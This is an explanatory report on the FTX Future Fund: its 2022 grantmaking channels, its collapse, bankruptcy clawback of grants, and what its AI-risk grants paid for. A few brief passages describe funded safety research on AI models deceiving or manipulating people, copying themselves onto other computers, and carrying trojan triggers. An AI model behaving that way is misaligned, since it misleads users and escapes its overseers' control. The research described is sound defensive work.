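# The 2022 collapse of the FTX Future Fund and what it did to funding for AI risk work

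## The Future Fund, its collapse and the funders around it

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that paid for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose owners supplied its money, went bankrupt. One of its main interests was the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, and while it operated it was among the larger donors to work on that risk. Most of the people who ran it, and many of those it paid, belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Their giving was longtermist, meaning that it aimed to improve the long-run future, in practice mostly by reducing risks from AI and pandemics.

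The closure hurt many groups at once, but probably not all kinds of work equally, and two kinds matter here: direct hazard work and capacity-building. Direct hazard work is research or policy work on a specific way AI could cause catastrophe. Examples include looking for ways to make a model's answers reflect the information it has, even when a false answer would please its users more, and testing whether a new model can deceive people or copy itself onto other computers. Capacity-building adds to the people, skills, institutions or tools available for later work. It can be specific to AI, like a summer programme that trains newcomers in alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), or general, like an office building that houses people working on pandemics and AI.

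Many organisations do both research and training. Research groups train the students they take on, and students on training programmes often write papers. So it makes more sense to sort grants by what the money was meant to fund than to sort organisations by reputation. That doesn't work for general-support grants, which recipients may spend however they like.

### Who else was paying in early 2022

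The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It spent tens of millions of dollars a year on AI risk. In 2021, it made a five-year, $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gave very roughly $10 million to $20 million a year across all its causes. The Long-Term Future Fund gave several million dollars a year and specialised in small grants, often to individuals.

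These donors were not fully independent of one another. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. A researcher whom Open Philanthropy had turned down would therefore still be asking partly for its money when applying to the smaller fund. A new donor with a separate fortune gave applicants an independent source of money as well as increasing the total available.

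### The launch

The FTX Future Fund (2022) announced that it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle distribute up to $1 billion, depending on how many outstanding projects it found. Its interests included safe AI development, catastrophic biological risk, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism. It particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

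Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who had set out at 20 to "earn to give", meaning to make as much as he could in order to donate it. He worked as a trader before founding FTX. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. All four held senior posts in the same group of companies, so the fund was closer to having one donor than four. Ellison ran Alameda Research, the trading firm Bankman-Fried had founded before FTX, and Wang and Singh were among FTX's top engineers. The fund also disclosed no endowment, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's (2023) summary of a Reuters investigation. Anyone promised money over several years was, in effect, relying on the future health of FTX.

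The Future Fund launched with a team of four: Nick Beckstead as chief executive, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders. Avital Balwit joined later. Such a small team needed outsiders to find projects for so much money, and it described its main goal for 2022 as "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models". It began with regranting (budgets for outside individuals to recommend grants), grants that staff found themselves and an open call for applications. The team also considered recruiting founders for projects it wanted to see, and said it would try something entirely different if the experiments failed.

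By June 2022 the fund had already passed its spending floor, with $132 million across 262 grants and investments, according to Reuters. Its lifetime total is less certain, partly because announced grants include promises as well as payments. The EA Forum's reference entry, *Future Fund*, puts the grants at around $100 million, which is less than the June figure. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* notes that its own Future Fund figure runs only to August 2022 and may be too high if many of those grants never reached their recipients.

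It was also unclear which legal entity was paying. University administrators wrote under the launch post asking for the foundation's full name, address and charitable status. State tax law and university policy required the University of California, Irvine, to check that the FTX Foundation was a registered US charity, but one administrator there could not confirm it. The name "Future Fund" covered several vehicles: a charitable foundation, accounts from which its board members could direct donations, and other entities for investments in companies. In the spring this was a nuisance for people filling in forms, but by the winter a grantee's legal position could depend on which vehicle had sent the money.

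### November 2022

On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported on the balance sheet of Alameda Research, which held a large part of its assets in FTT, a token that FTX had issued. If the token's price fell, Alameda might be unable to pay its debts, and nobody outside the two companies knew how much of that debt it owed to FTX. On 6 November the head of Binance, a rival exchange, said that Binance would sell its FTT. FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money.

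An exchange that keeps its customers' deposits can survive a rush of withdrawals like this. FTX stopped processing withdrawals on 8 November. Binance offered to buy it that day and backed out the next. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that Bankman-Fried's wealth had fallen by nearly 94%. Federal prosecutors later accused him of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at Alameda. He denied it, and a jury convicted him in November 2023.

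The Future Fund's whole team resigned on Thursday 10 November. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer do their work or process grants, and that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the businesses behind the foundation. For grantees the sentence that mattered was the one about money already promised. It looked likely, they wrote, that "there are many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". They gave an email address for grantees and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity. (The American Bankruptcy Institute dates the resignation to the 11th, but Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022), which appeared on the 11th, already has it as "yesterday".)

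FTX filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 11 November, and John Ray III replaced Bankman-Fried, who resigned as chief executive. The petition covered 134 companies. Within ten days of the CoinDesk story, the Future Fund had lost its donors and its staff. Open Philanthropy, the obvious alternative funder, paused most of its new longtermist commitments the same month.

### Three positions for a grantee

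What this did to a particular grantee depended on how far its money had got.

Some grantees had been promised money but not paid. Those with a binding agreement could file a claim in the bankruptcy as unsecured creditors, meaning creditors with no collateral to seize, while those with only an encouraging email might not have had a claim. In *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), Open Philanthropy's managing counsel thought it unclear whether anything would be left for unsecured creditors, especially those who had not been depositors on the exchange.

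Other grantees had received their money and spent it on the work. Unless someone asked for it back, they lost only the renewal they had hoped for, though that might be enough to close a new organisation with one donor.

The rest had received money that the bankruptcy estate might demand back. The estate is the pool of a bankrupt company's assets, which its managers gather for the creditors, and recovering money that the company paid out before it failed is called clawback. Grantees could owe this money even if they had already spent it. One organisation could easily have spent one instalment, kept another in the bank and never received a third. The Reuters investigation found both problems at universities, where researchers held more than $13 million in Future Fund grants. Some did not receive the money they had been promised, and others were trying to repay their grants before anyone ordered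 them to.

### How clawback works, with an invented grant

Suppose a small US charity called Harbour Lab signs an agreement in June 2022 with an FTX company, which promises it $300,000 for AI research in three instalments. Harbour Lab is invented, but its timing is similar to that of many real grantees.

| Instalment | What happened to it | Harbour Lab's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 due 1 July 2022 | Arrived and went on salaries | Open to a fraudulent-transfer claim |
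| $100,000 due 15 September 2022 | Arrived and is still in the bank | Open to a preference claim and a fraudulent-transfer claim |
| $100,000 due 15 December 2022 | Never arrived | Harbour Lab is an unsecured creditor |

The September payment is the one the estate could most obviously try to undo. Section 547 of the bankruptcy title of the U.S. Code (2024) lets the estate undo some late payments, known as preferences, to stop a failing company from paying favoured creditors in its last weeks while the others get nothing. The payment must have gone to a creditor, for a debt that already existed, while the company was insolvent. It must have been made within 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, or within a year if the creditor was an insider. It must also have left the creditor better off than it would have been in a liquidation without the payment.

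Harbour Lab seems to meet all of these conditions. It became a creditor when it signed the agreement in June, and the September payment, made 57 days before the filing, discharged that earlier debt. The law presumes that a company was insolvent during the 90 days before it filed, so the estate does not have to begin by proving insolvency. The difficulty comes from the signed agreement, which would normally reassure a grantee. If FTX had sent the money as an unexpected gift in September, there would have been no earlier debt and the preference rule would not have applied.

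The recipient can raise defences but has to prove them. The estate cannot recover a payment made in exchange for new value, meaning money or its equivalent in goods, services or credit, or one that paid an ordinary debt in the ordinary course of both sides' affairs. In business bankruptcies like this one, preference claims also did not apply below $7,575. The new-value defence looks weak for Harbour Lab, since its research may help the world but gives FTX nothing of monetary value in return. The ordinary-course defence is better because the instalment came on schedule, although the fund was less than a year old and had had little time to establish an ordinary course of payment.

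Lawyers gave different assessments of the risk to grantees. Open Philanthropy's counsel wrote that the estate would probably ask for all or part of any money that an FTX company in the bankruptcy had paid since about 11 August. A commenter under the post had spoken to lawyers who, as he understood them, thought preference claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. These assessments could both be right because, as another commenter pointed out, demand letters cost little to send, and the estate might send one even with little chance of winning in court.

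The July payment is too old to be a preference, but a different rule reaches back two years. Section 548 of the U.S. Code's bankruptcy title covers fraudulent transfers, and despite the name the recipient need not have done anything wrong. There are two ways to bring such a claim:

- **Actual fraud.** The company made the payment with intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors.
- **Constructive fraud.** The company received less than reasonably equivalent value for the payment and was in bad financial shape, for instance because it was insolvent at the time or the payment made it so.

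Donors almost always get little of financial value in return for a grant, so constructive fraud is the natural claim against a charity. The estate would still have to prove the state of FTX's finances in July without the help of a presumption. People disagreed about this in late 2022. In the discussion under *Process for returning FTX funds announced*, a forum post about the estate's arrangements for voluntary repayment, one participant said that FTX had been solvent when it made at least some of the payments.

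A recipient who acted in good faith may keep the money to the extent that it gave value in return. Value means property, or the satisfaction of a debt that the company owed. Harbour Lab's signature helps it here, because the July payment satisfied a debt. The estate would respond by attacking the June promise itself, since the statute lets it undo obligations as well as payments. Section 548 also shields many charitable gifts from constructive-fraud claims, but only gifts by natural persons, so it does not protect gifts from FTX companies.

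Grantees that the bankrupt companies had not paid directly had a stronger argument. If FTX paid a charity that was not itself bankrupt, and that charity then paid Harbour Lab, the lab would be a later recipient. The estate generally cannot recover from a later recipient who took the money for value, in good faith and without knowing that the original payment was open to challenge. A grantee's position therefore depended partly on which of the fund's several entities had paid it, and many grantees spent the winter trying to find out which one had sent their wire transfer. It is hard to say how well the argument would have held up in court. According to court papers on a settlement with one large recipient, cited by a commenter in a thread on *habryka's Quick takes*, people who had received grants through that recipient may have had additional defences. But estate lawyers have a strong incentive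 to mention such defences when they want a judge to approve a settlement.

In the worst case, Harbour Lab keeps none of the $300,000 it planned on. It never receives the December instalment, has to return the September one, and owes another $100,000 that it has already paid to its staff, plus legal fees.

### What the estate recovered

Most of this was handled through letters and settlements. In the May 2024 post *FTX Examiner Report*, Open Philanthropy's lawyers quoted the findings of the court's independent examiner, who described a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by the FTX group. The estate's lawyers pursued the largest donations first and worked down. They had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, and had concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to pursue than they would bring in. The cut-off was unclear, since the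 same post mentions many grantees who had received letters about amounts under $50,000.

These figures cover the whole FTX group's donations to all causes, so the $70 million is not a measure of money taken out of AI risk work. They do suggest that the cost of clawback fell mainly on large organisations with reserves, which were the most attractive targets and the most able to settle. Individuals with small grants were fairly safe in the end, but they could not have known that in 2022.

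The estate had until November 2024, a period of two years, to sue. It does not appear to have sought an extension, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a forum post from January 2025. Recipients whom it had not sued by then, and who had not signed an agreement to pause the limitation period, should be safe under US bankruptcy law, even if they had received a demand letter. One commenter in New Zealand noted that his country's limit was six years, though he doubted that anyone would hire lawyers there over a modest grant. Another commenter decided, once the deadline had passed, to give his entire grant to global poverty charities.

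For up to two years, some grantees held money that they could not prudently spend. Harbour Lab might have left its September instalment in the bank until the end of 2024 and only then learned that it could keep the money, too late to hire the researcher it had wanted in 2023.

### The Anthropic stake

Press totals for FTX's "AI funding" sometimes include the FTX group's 2021 investment of $500 million in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. This investment was not a Future Fund grant. It was nearly four times the $132 million that the Future Fund had put into all its causes by June 2022, so it makes up most of any total that combines the two.

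The group bought shares in Anthropic for $500 million and could expect to profit from them. Some of the money presumably paid for safety research, but Anthropic also builds and sells AI systems, and there is no good way to tell how much went to each. Anthropic already had the cash when the group went bankrupt, so the bankruptcy didn't leave a gap in its budget as it did in Harbour Lab's. The group's shares did need a new owner.

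The FTX estate held 7.84% of Anthropic, according to its own motion, which The Block reported in *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic*. The court approved a sale procedure in February 2024, after a compromise with a group of customers who had objected, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported. The estate first sold most of the shares for $884 million. The buyers included an investment company tied to the Abu Dhabi government, which took nearly $500 million worth, the trading firm Jane Street at nearly $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity at just over $44 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The estate sold the remaining shares a few months later for about $450 million.

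The proceeds totaled more than two and a half times what FTX had paid and went to the estate for its creditors.

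## How the Future Fund gave money: regranting, open call and staff grants

By June 2022, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments through three channels. Outside recommenders found most of the projects, but more than half of the money went to 25 projects that the fund's own staff had picked. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) gives the total for each channel, and dividing each total by the channel's number of grants gives its average.

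| Channel | Grants | Total | Average grant | Grants of $500,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31 million | about $185,000 | 11, worth $23 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million or $27 million | $377,000 or $391,000 | 14, worth $15 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | about $73 million | about $2.9 million | 16, worth $71 million |
| All | 262 | about $132 million | about $504,000 | 41, worth $109 million |

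The team put the open call's total at $26 million in its summary and $27 million in its detailed account. The difference is probably rounding, and the higher figure fits the overall total slightly better.

### Regranting

Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022) announced the regranting scheme on 28 February, writing that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. The fund wanted to use local knowledge. For example, a professor may know for months that a good student is about to leave the field, while a grantmaker hears of the student only if the student applies. About 20 people tried the scheme first, and by early April there were more than 100 regrantors. The fund set aside over $100 million for them to use by the end of September, as much as the minimum it had planned to spend on everything that year.

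A regrantor looked for a project, talked to the people who would run it and sent the fund a recommendation. Staff presumed they would approve it and checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the effective altruism community. They usually replied within 72 hours. If they approved the grant, the fund paid the grantee directly. A regrantor's budget, which ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, was therefore a limit on what that person could recommend.

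More than 50 other people, called grant recommenders, had no budget. They filled in a shorter form, and staff gave their recommendations some deference. The fund assigned people partly at random to different versions of the scheme so that it could compare the versions.

Speed mattered most when a grantee had another offer. Beckstead and colleagues gave the example of Braden Leach, a Berkeley law student who had written a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention. A regrantor found the paper and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy while a law firm was waiting for his answer to a job offer. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach chose the biosecurity work.

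The fund paid regrantors for both the volume and the quality of their grants, and those who did well could also get a larger budget. Paying for volume gave regrantors a reason to recommend doubtful projects, which the quality element should have offset. But the fund judged quality partly by whether it later gave money to projects the regrantors had started, so a regrantor could gain by guessing what staff would like, even though the scheme was meant to find projects staff would miss. One person whom a regrantor had approached later said that the regrantor seemed stressed and seemed to be looking mostly for ideas the team would accept.

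By mid-June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. Of the 168 regrants, 110 were for less than $50,000 each and totalled about $2 million. These included more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to do research or study over the summer. The 11 largest regrants totalled $23 million, roughly three-quarters of all the money regranted, and included $2 million to launch the Swift Centre, a forecasting group. The mid-sized grants included some odder projects, such as $150,000 for the memoir of Moncef Slaoui, who had directed Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid vaccines.

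### The open call

Anyone could apply to the open call, which ran for three weeks from 28 February. The fund published a list of projects it wanted to see, kept the application form short and advertised on Twitter. It received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69 of them, or 4%.

According to *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (Beckstead, 2022), two people reviewed every application, and the fund also consulted two or more experts in the field on most of the applications it ended up funding. The first reviewers scored applications out of ten. They gave 43% at least a four, meaning that funding was plausible, and 20% at least a six, meaning that the application deserved fairly close consideration. The fund funded 18% of the applications that scored six or more. These made up roughly 60 of the 69 grants, so an application that scored below six had almost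 no chance.

Most applicants had an answer within about two weeks. Roughly 12% of applications took longer because they were complex, expensive, late or in a field that the team didn't know well. Most applications were easy to reject because they had little to do with the fund's interests, and staff spent much of their time arguing about borderline cases. Staff complained that many proposals were vague and said they would rather see a first draft or prototype than an abstract description.

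The successful projects included $1.2 million for SecureBio to hire staff for work on DNA screening and pandemic warning systems, and $140,000 for research into whether electromagnetic radiation can inactivate viruses. Open-call grants were typically bigger than regrants, and only six of the 69 were for less than $50,000.

### Staff grants

The 25 staff grants went to projects that staff had heard about and thought were a good idea. They didn't test a new way of giving, as Beckstead had funded projects in much the same way in his previous job at Open Philanthropy.

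The largest was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, for its own grantmaking on global priorities research, nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist issues. About $14 million went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. The fund also invested $10 million in HelixNano to test a Covid vaccine, and gave $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship and summer programme for high school students. These four came to about $44 million, a third of what the fund had committed by June.

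The Longview grant is hard to assign to one channel, because the fund gave the money to another grantmaker to distribute. The team described it as another experiment in regranting. Counting it as regranting raises the amount given to outside grantmakers from $31 million to $46 million, still well under half of the total.

### Many small grants, a few very large ones

By number of grants, the Future Fund mostly supported individuals and small projects. It made 119 of its grants (45%) for less than $50,000, and these averaged about $17,000. Another 102 were between $50,000 and $500,000.

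Most of the Future Fund's money went to organisations with large budgets or large plans. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more totalled $109 million, or 83% of the money, while the 119 smallest grants totalled about $2 million, or 1.5%. Few grants were near the overall average of about $504,000, and most were far smaller.

Who lost most in November 2022 depends on which of these counts is used. Many of the people who lost a funder had received enough for a summer or a year of work, while most of the missing dollars would have gone to a few dozen organisations. Some of the lost funding may also have been easier to replace than the rest. The fund thought that other donors would have backed the best of its staff grants anyway, but that it would never have heard of most of the regrants without its regrantors. If that was right, recipients of small regrants had fewer obvious funders to approach. But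 the fund made this judgment while money was plentiful, and after November an organisation with a $14 million grant to replace could not count on finding another donor of that size.

### What the fund thought of its own experiments

The team liked regranting best. It judged the regrants about as good as its other grants, and they took less than half as much staff time per dollar as open call grants. Regrantor selection and budget sizes also caused less quarrelling than the team had feared.

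The Future Fund was less enthusiastic about the open call, which took about twice as long as it had hoped. It thought staff could produce more than twice as much value per hour by doing other things, and it planned no new call for the next couple of months. The staff grants had gone as expected. They were good and worth the time spent on them, but the team didn't think they could grow enough to use very large sums.

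Some of these comparisons are less reliable than they look. In the comments on the update, Dominik Peters asked whether the fund had counted the regrantors' time when it compared the channels. If it hadn't, some of the work it appeared to save had just moved from staff to paid outsiders. Owen Cotton-Barratt added that applicants had probably spent far more time on the open call, and that an hour of an applicant's time shouldn't count the same as an hour of a grantmaker's.

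As a measure of how well regrantors had chosen, the team also said it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by dollar value, even without deferring much to the regrantor. This figure is weak evidence about the 110 small grants, because 11 large ones made up about three-quarters of the dollars. Staff could have doubted every grant under $50,000 and still reported a similar number.

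Another possible explanation for the disappointing open call is that it was too short to reach people who weren't already paying attention. The fund had hoped to attract founders from neighbouring fields, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk, but most of the applications it liked came from people already in its areas of interest or in effective altruism. One commenter pointed out that three weeks is very little time for someone outside the movement, perhaps with a full-time job, to think of a fundable project. Another, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter and was already connected to effective altruism, hadn't heard of the fund until mid-April, after the deadline. The fund had also asked for ambition and received requests for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, but it had wanted projects that would start small and could grow.

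These verdicts came four months after the launch and less than three months after the regranting scheme reached its full size. Hardly any grantee could have produced results by then. The team acknowledged this and said it was too early to judge new projects, new people and wasteful spending. It was still developing a standard way to estimate cost-effectiveness. Beckstead had explained in May that staff roughly calculated expected value for a minority of decisions, mainly when they disagreed about a large grant or a whole field.

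Parker Whitfill suggested that the fund could get better evidence by assessing applicants, including those it had rejected, a few years later and comparing those just above and just below the funding cut-off. It could also use the random element in choosing regrantors to learn what makes a good one. Both ideas would work only if the fund lasted several years.

### Secret regrantors and undisclosed grants

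The fund did not publish a list of its regrantors. When a forum member asked for one so that people could write to regrantors who shared their interests, several others defended the secrecy. Jeff Kaufman expected applicants to overwhelm anyone on a public list. Ryan Carey thought a list would make the system easy to manipulate, since someone with a harmful project would need to persuade only one regrantor. Another commenter, Gavin, worried about flattery, because a former grantmaker had told him they quit partly over people sucking up for money.

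Gavin also warned that private regranting could lead to nepotism, make regrantors less accountable and encourage people to spend time socialising in the San Francisco Bay Area in the hope of meeting the right person. Strangers had been able to apply through the open call, but the fund decided not to repeat it soon, and he wanted to know how it would find people outside its networks. He suggested that regrantors publish anonymous posts about what they were looking for, with a form attached.

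To prevent favouritism, the fund screened every recommendation for conflicts of interest. This may have worked, but outsiders could not check whether a regrantor had funded friends. The case for keeping regrantors' names secret is weaker after a grant than before it, when applicants might pester or deceive them, although naming them afterwards would still tell future applicants whom to approach. Manifund, a later regranting platform that credits the Future Fund with the model, publishes the regrantor's name and reasons with each grant despite this drawback.

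Some grants were secret too. Peter Wildeford noted in May 2022 that it was hard to criticise the fund's choices when it had not disclosed many of them. Bankman-Fried agreed, but said he was confused about where the complaints about specific, unnamed grants were coming from. The fund put up pages of its public grants at the end of June, which helped but still left some grants undisclosed. After the collapse a grantee wrote, in Deogin's (2022) *Some important questions for the EA Leadership*, that the fund had refused to list his or her grant on its website, and asked how many others it had left out. Habryka replied with a guess based on his experience at a different funder, EA Funds, that about 20% of its money went out privately, mostly to individuals who strongly preferred it. Nobody in the exchange gave a figure for the Future Fund, so it is unclear how many grants are missing from lists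 of its grants.

### Speed, checks and silence

By May 2022 some people believed the fund approved almost anything, an attitude that Beckstead summarised as "YOLO #sendit" and said was inaccurate. He described what a typical grant had to go through:

1. A staff member or regrantor recommended it.
2. A staff member screened it for warning signs and, where necessary, asked others about legal risks, publicity, other funders' work and harm to the community.
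3. Technical experts reviewed it if the subject called for them.
4. A second staff member endorsed it.
5. Someone else reviewed it independently and signed it off.

This is a reasonable number of checks for a small team, which also relied on more than a dozen outside advisers. For regrants, staff deliberately concentrated on preventing harm and left the merits largely to the regrantor, so a useless but harmless project could pass easily. That choice is defensible for a $10,000 grant to a student, but harder to defend for a grant of several million dollars, where a few more days of checking would cost little compared with the grant itself.

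In a post later in 2022, the blogger Trevor Klee objected that so much money was leading people in effective altruism to expect to receive money rather than give it. A defender of the fund answered that a donor who never backs projects that look bad is being too cautious, because a few large successes can make up for many failures. Klee accepted that ambitious projects often fail, but thought that losing money to a dishonest or self-interested applicant was a different kind of mistake. The head of one funding competition he criticised said that he had misdescribed several of its projects. Asked about the post after the bankruptcy, Klee wrote that FTX had been "spending money like they stole it" and that he stood by his criticism more firmly than before. The fraud doesn't prove him right about the grants, since stolen money can still pay for good work.

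Other applicants found the process too slow. The fund had said it aimed to decide on most proposals within 14 days, but some applicants waited much longer. One had expected to hear by 20 April and was still waiting on 10 May, after writing to ask. Another commenter thought the missed deadlines suggested that the fund had misjudged either its own capacity or the difficulty of the work. Beckstead pointed out that the website had allowed for exceptions and that about 99% of applicants had a decision by then.

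The longest argument was about the fund's decision to reject more than 1,600 applications without giving reasons. This mattered more coming from such a prominent funder, because established organisations had to explain the rejection to their own supporters. Beckstead replied that feedback would take staff away from making grants, and that badly worded comments could lead to public rows or threats of lawsuits. Bankman-Fried called constructive feedback on thousands of applications impossible. Ferenc Huszár argued that if the fund was confident it had read thousands of proposals well enough to allocate $100 million or more, it should be able to say something useful about them.

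Huszár's argument goes a little too far, since rejecting a weak proposal takes less time than explaining the rejection to the applicant. But the fund's critics suggested a quicker form of feedback, using a few standard explanations, such as that a project was out of scope or that the team doubted the plan. John Maxwell had worked at TripleByte, a recruitment company that gave feedback to every candidate. Interviewers there ticked boxes that added ready-made advice to an email, which took about 30 seconds per candidate, and fears of lawsuits and bad publicity turned out to be much exaggerated. Beckstead said that the fund would reconsider giving feedback before its next open call, but it never held another.

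Almost all of this concerned how the fund chose its grantees. Wildeford came closest to identifying the danger that ended the fund. On 13 May he asked whether putting "FTX" in the fund's name had been a mistake, because a scandal at the exchange could damage effective altruism whether or not the movement deserved it. Nobody from the fund answered. In September his comment had 21 points from readers and ranked eighth of 16 on the page, and it reached 114 points only later. His warning was about reputation, and he did not ask whether grantees would be paid if the exchange failed.

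### Looking back at the regranting trial

The fund had planned to review the trial systematically in October. The team resigned the next month, apparently without having published a review.

In the weeks after the collapse, forum members argued about whether regranting had spread power. One former regrantor, who admitted to being biased, thought it was effective altruism's biggest attempt to decentralise funding, though he also thought the stolen money made it unacceptable. Others replied that the fund's few staff had kept a veto over every grant. Staff did use the veto, at least on recommendations from people without budgets. One grant recommender reported that the fund had approved 11 of 21 recommendations, worth only 32% of the money requested. Regrantors with budgets probably had a larger share approved.

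Regranting decentralised the search for projects much more than control of the money. More than 100 people could look for good ideas, but they all needed approval from the same staff and money from FTX, so they all lost their unspent budgets when FTX failed.

In the summer of 2022, a freelance researcher received two grants totalling $33,000 to find or train research analysts. She recalled "some but not much oversight" in *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite*, a post on the blog Aceso Under Glass. When her project ended with about a fifth of the money left, her regrantor let her redirect the remainder to anything reasonable. FTX also told her that she didn't need to pay tax on the grants. At the time she attributed this to effective altruism's usual messiness, but she later called it the clearest sign she had received that something was wrong.

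## What the Future Fund's AI grants paid for

By June 2022, the Future Fund had made more grants for AI than for any other cause, but it had put more money into effective altruism and into biological risk. Its 76 AI grants came to $20 million, about 15% of what it had committed. The 61 grants it filed under effective altruism, a category that includes conferences and student groups, came to $34 million.

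Beckstead and colleagues also gave the figures for each channel. Because of rounding, some rows don't add up exactly.

| The fund's category | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 60 grants, $11M | 15 grants, $5M | 1 grant, $5M | 76 grants, $20M |
| Effective altruism | 41 grants, $7M | 10 grants, $3M | 10 grants, $24M | 61 grants, $34M |
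| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 11 grants, $1M | 16 grants, $12M | 3 grants, $18M | 30 grants, $30M |

Regrantors put about 35% of their money into AI, while the fund's own staff put about 7% of theirs. Staff gave nearly five times as much to effective altruism as to AI. One likely reason for staff's smaller AI share is that they mostly made large grants, and few AI safety groups in early 2022 could use several million dollars. Regrantors could fund individual researchers. Their largest AI grant was $5 million to Ought, a research group, and the other 59 averaged about $100,000.

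These categories don't show how much went to direct hazard work and how much to capacity-building. The AI category includes summer schools as well as research, and the effective altruism category leaves out two of the largest capacity-building grants, to Longview Philanthropy and the Atlas Fellowship. Staff made only one grant in the "Other" category, for $15 million, which must be the Longview grant. The $5 million for Atlas was almost certainly under "Empowering Exceptional People", where three staff grants totalled $5 million. Adding both to the effective altruism grants gives $54 million, well over twice the AI total.

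A later estimate based on the fund's grants database puts its AI safety grants at about $32 million between February and August 2022, $12 million more than the June figure. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund said it had awarded $160 million in total by 1 September, about $28 million more than in June. If both AI figures are right and use the same definition, AI received about 43% of the new money. This is possible, since regrantors favoured AI and were still spending their budgets, but the later estimate may also use a broader definition of AI safety.

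### Sorting the public grants

The fund published short descriptions of many of its grants. A copy of its public lists from late July 2022 has 112 entries worth $91.3 million, which can be sorted by the purpose given in each description. Prizes for research on AI risk, for example, count as direct hazard work. Training, recruitment, events and outreach count as AI-specific capacity if they are about AI risk, and as general capacity otherwise. General capacity also covers shared offices, services for other organisations and money for other grantmakers.

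If a grant's description mentions several purposes, the grant goes under the main one. Grants with no clear main purpose go under "everything else", as do grants for other subjects, such as voting reform.

| What the money was for | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hazard work on AI | 20 | $10.4M |
| AI-specific capacity | 11 | $1.8M |
| General capacity | 32 | $42.5M |
| Forecasting and expert surveys | 9 | $5.5M |
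| Biosecurity and medicine | 17 | $23.5M |
| Everything else | 23 | $7.6M |
| All | 112 | $91.3M |

Forecasting has its own row because it is hard to classify. A prediction platform is a tool for later work, so it would count as capacity, but a team paid to produce forecasts is already doing the work. The capacity total excludes these grants, so it may be too low.

### The research

Ought received $5 million, almost half of the money for direct hazard work, for Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model. Elicit's connection with AI risk was process-based supervision, in which people check the steps a system takes and not just its final answer. If each step is small enough to check, people may be able to catch a mistake or a deception even when the work is too difficult to judge by its result.

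Seven university researchers received another $4 million in total. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Lionel Levine at Cornell, who planned to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators in the mathematics department. The fund cited his application as a notable example of an AI project it might not have considered without the open call, though it thought the call had found fewer such projects than it had hoped.

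Two of the university grants went to Berkeley. Anca Dragan's $800,000 grant was for work on how AI systems learn what people value. A system that learns from people's choices can mistake a coincidence for a preference. If someone always takes the quieter road to avoid a dangerous junction, the system might infer that they like quiet, and it would then choose badly in a new town. Dragan's project looked for the features that cause people's preferences, so that what the system learned would still hold in unfamiliar situations.

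Sergey Levine received $600,000 to study whether language models could become deceptive or manipulative when combined with offline reinforcement learning, which trains a system to pursue a goal using records of past behaviour rather than live trial and error. A model trained this way on records of conversations might learn to say whatever gets people to act in ways that further its goal, whether or not it is true.

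Gabriel Recchia at Cambridge had a $380,000 grant to train versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to find flaws in other models' arguments. He planned to test whether the criticisms helped people without expert knowledge decide which arguments were sound. Daniel Brown at the University of Utah had $280,000 to work on practical ways to check whether an AI system's values match its user's. The remaining two grants were $380,000 for Olle Häggström at Chalmers University of Technology, who planned outreach and policy work alongside his research on AI risk, and $100,000 for research assistants for Claudia Shi, a PhD student at Columbia.

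The fund spent much less on competitions. It put $250,000 into prizes for finding tasks at which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Models usually improve with size, so an exception may be an early sign of a problem that will grow. The fund also gave $155,000 to a contest to train AI systems in the video game Minecraft using human feedback, and $50,000 to one on detecting trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a neural network suddenly change its behaviour. The smallest amount, $30,000, was for prizes for papers on making computer vision systems harder to fool.

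Three more projects received $722,000 in total. AI Impacts repeated a 2016 survey of AI experts on when machines would outperform people, a small group built a quantitative model of AI risk, and a mathematician joined Vanessa Kosoy's work on the theory of learning systems. The survey loosely fits the definition of direct hazard work, since it was more about timing than any particular danger, but it cost only $250,000.

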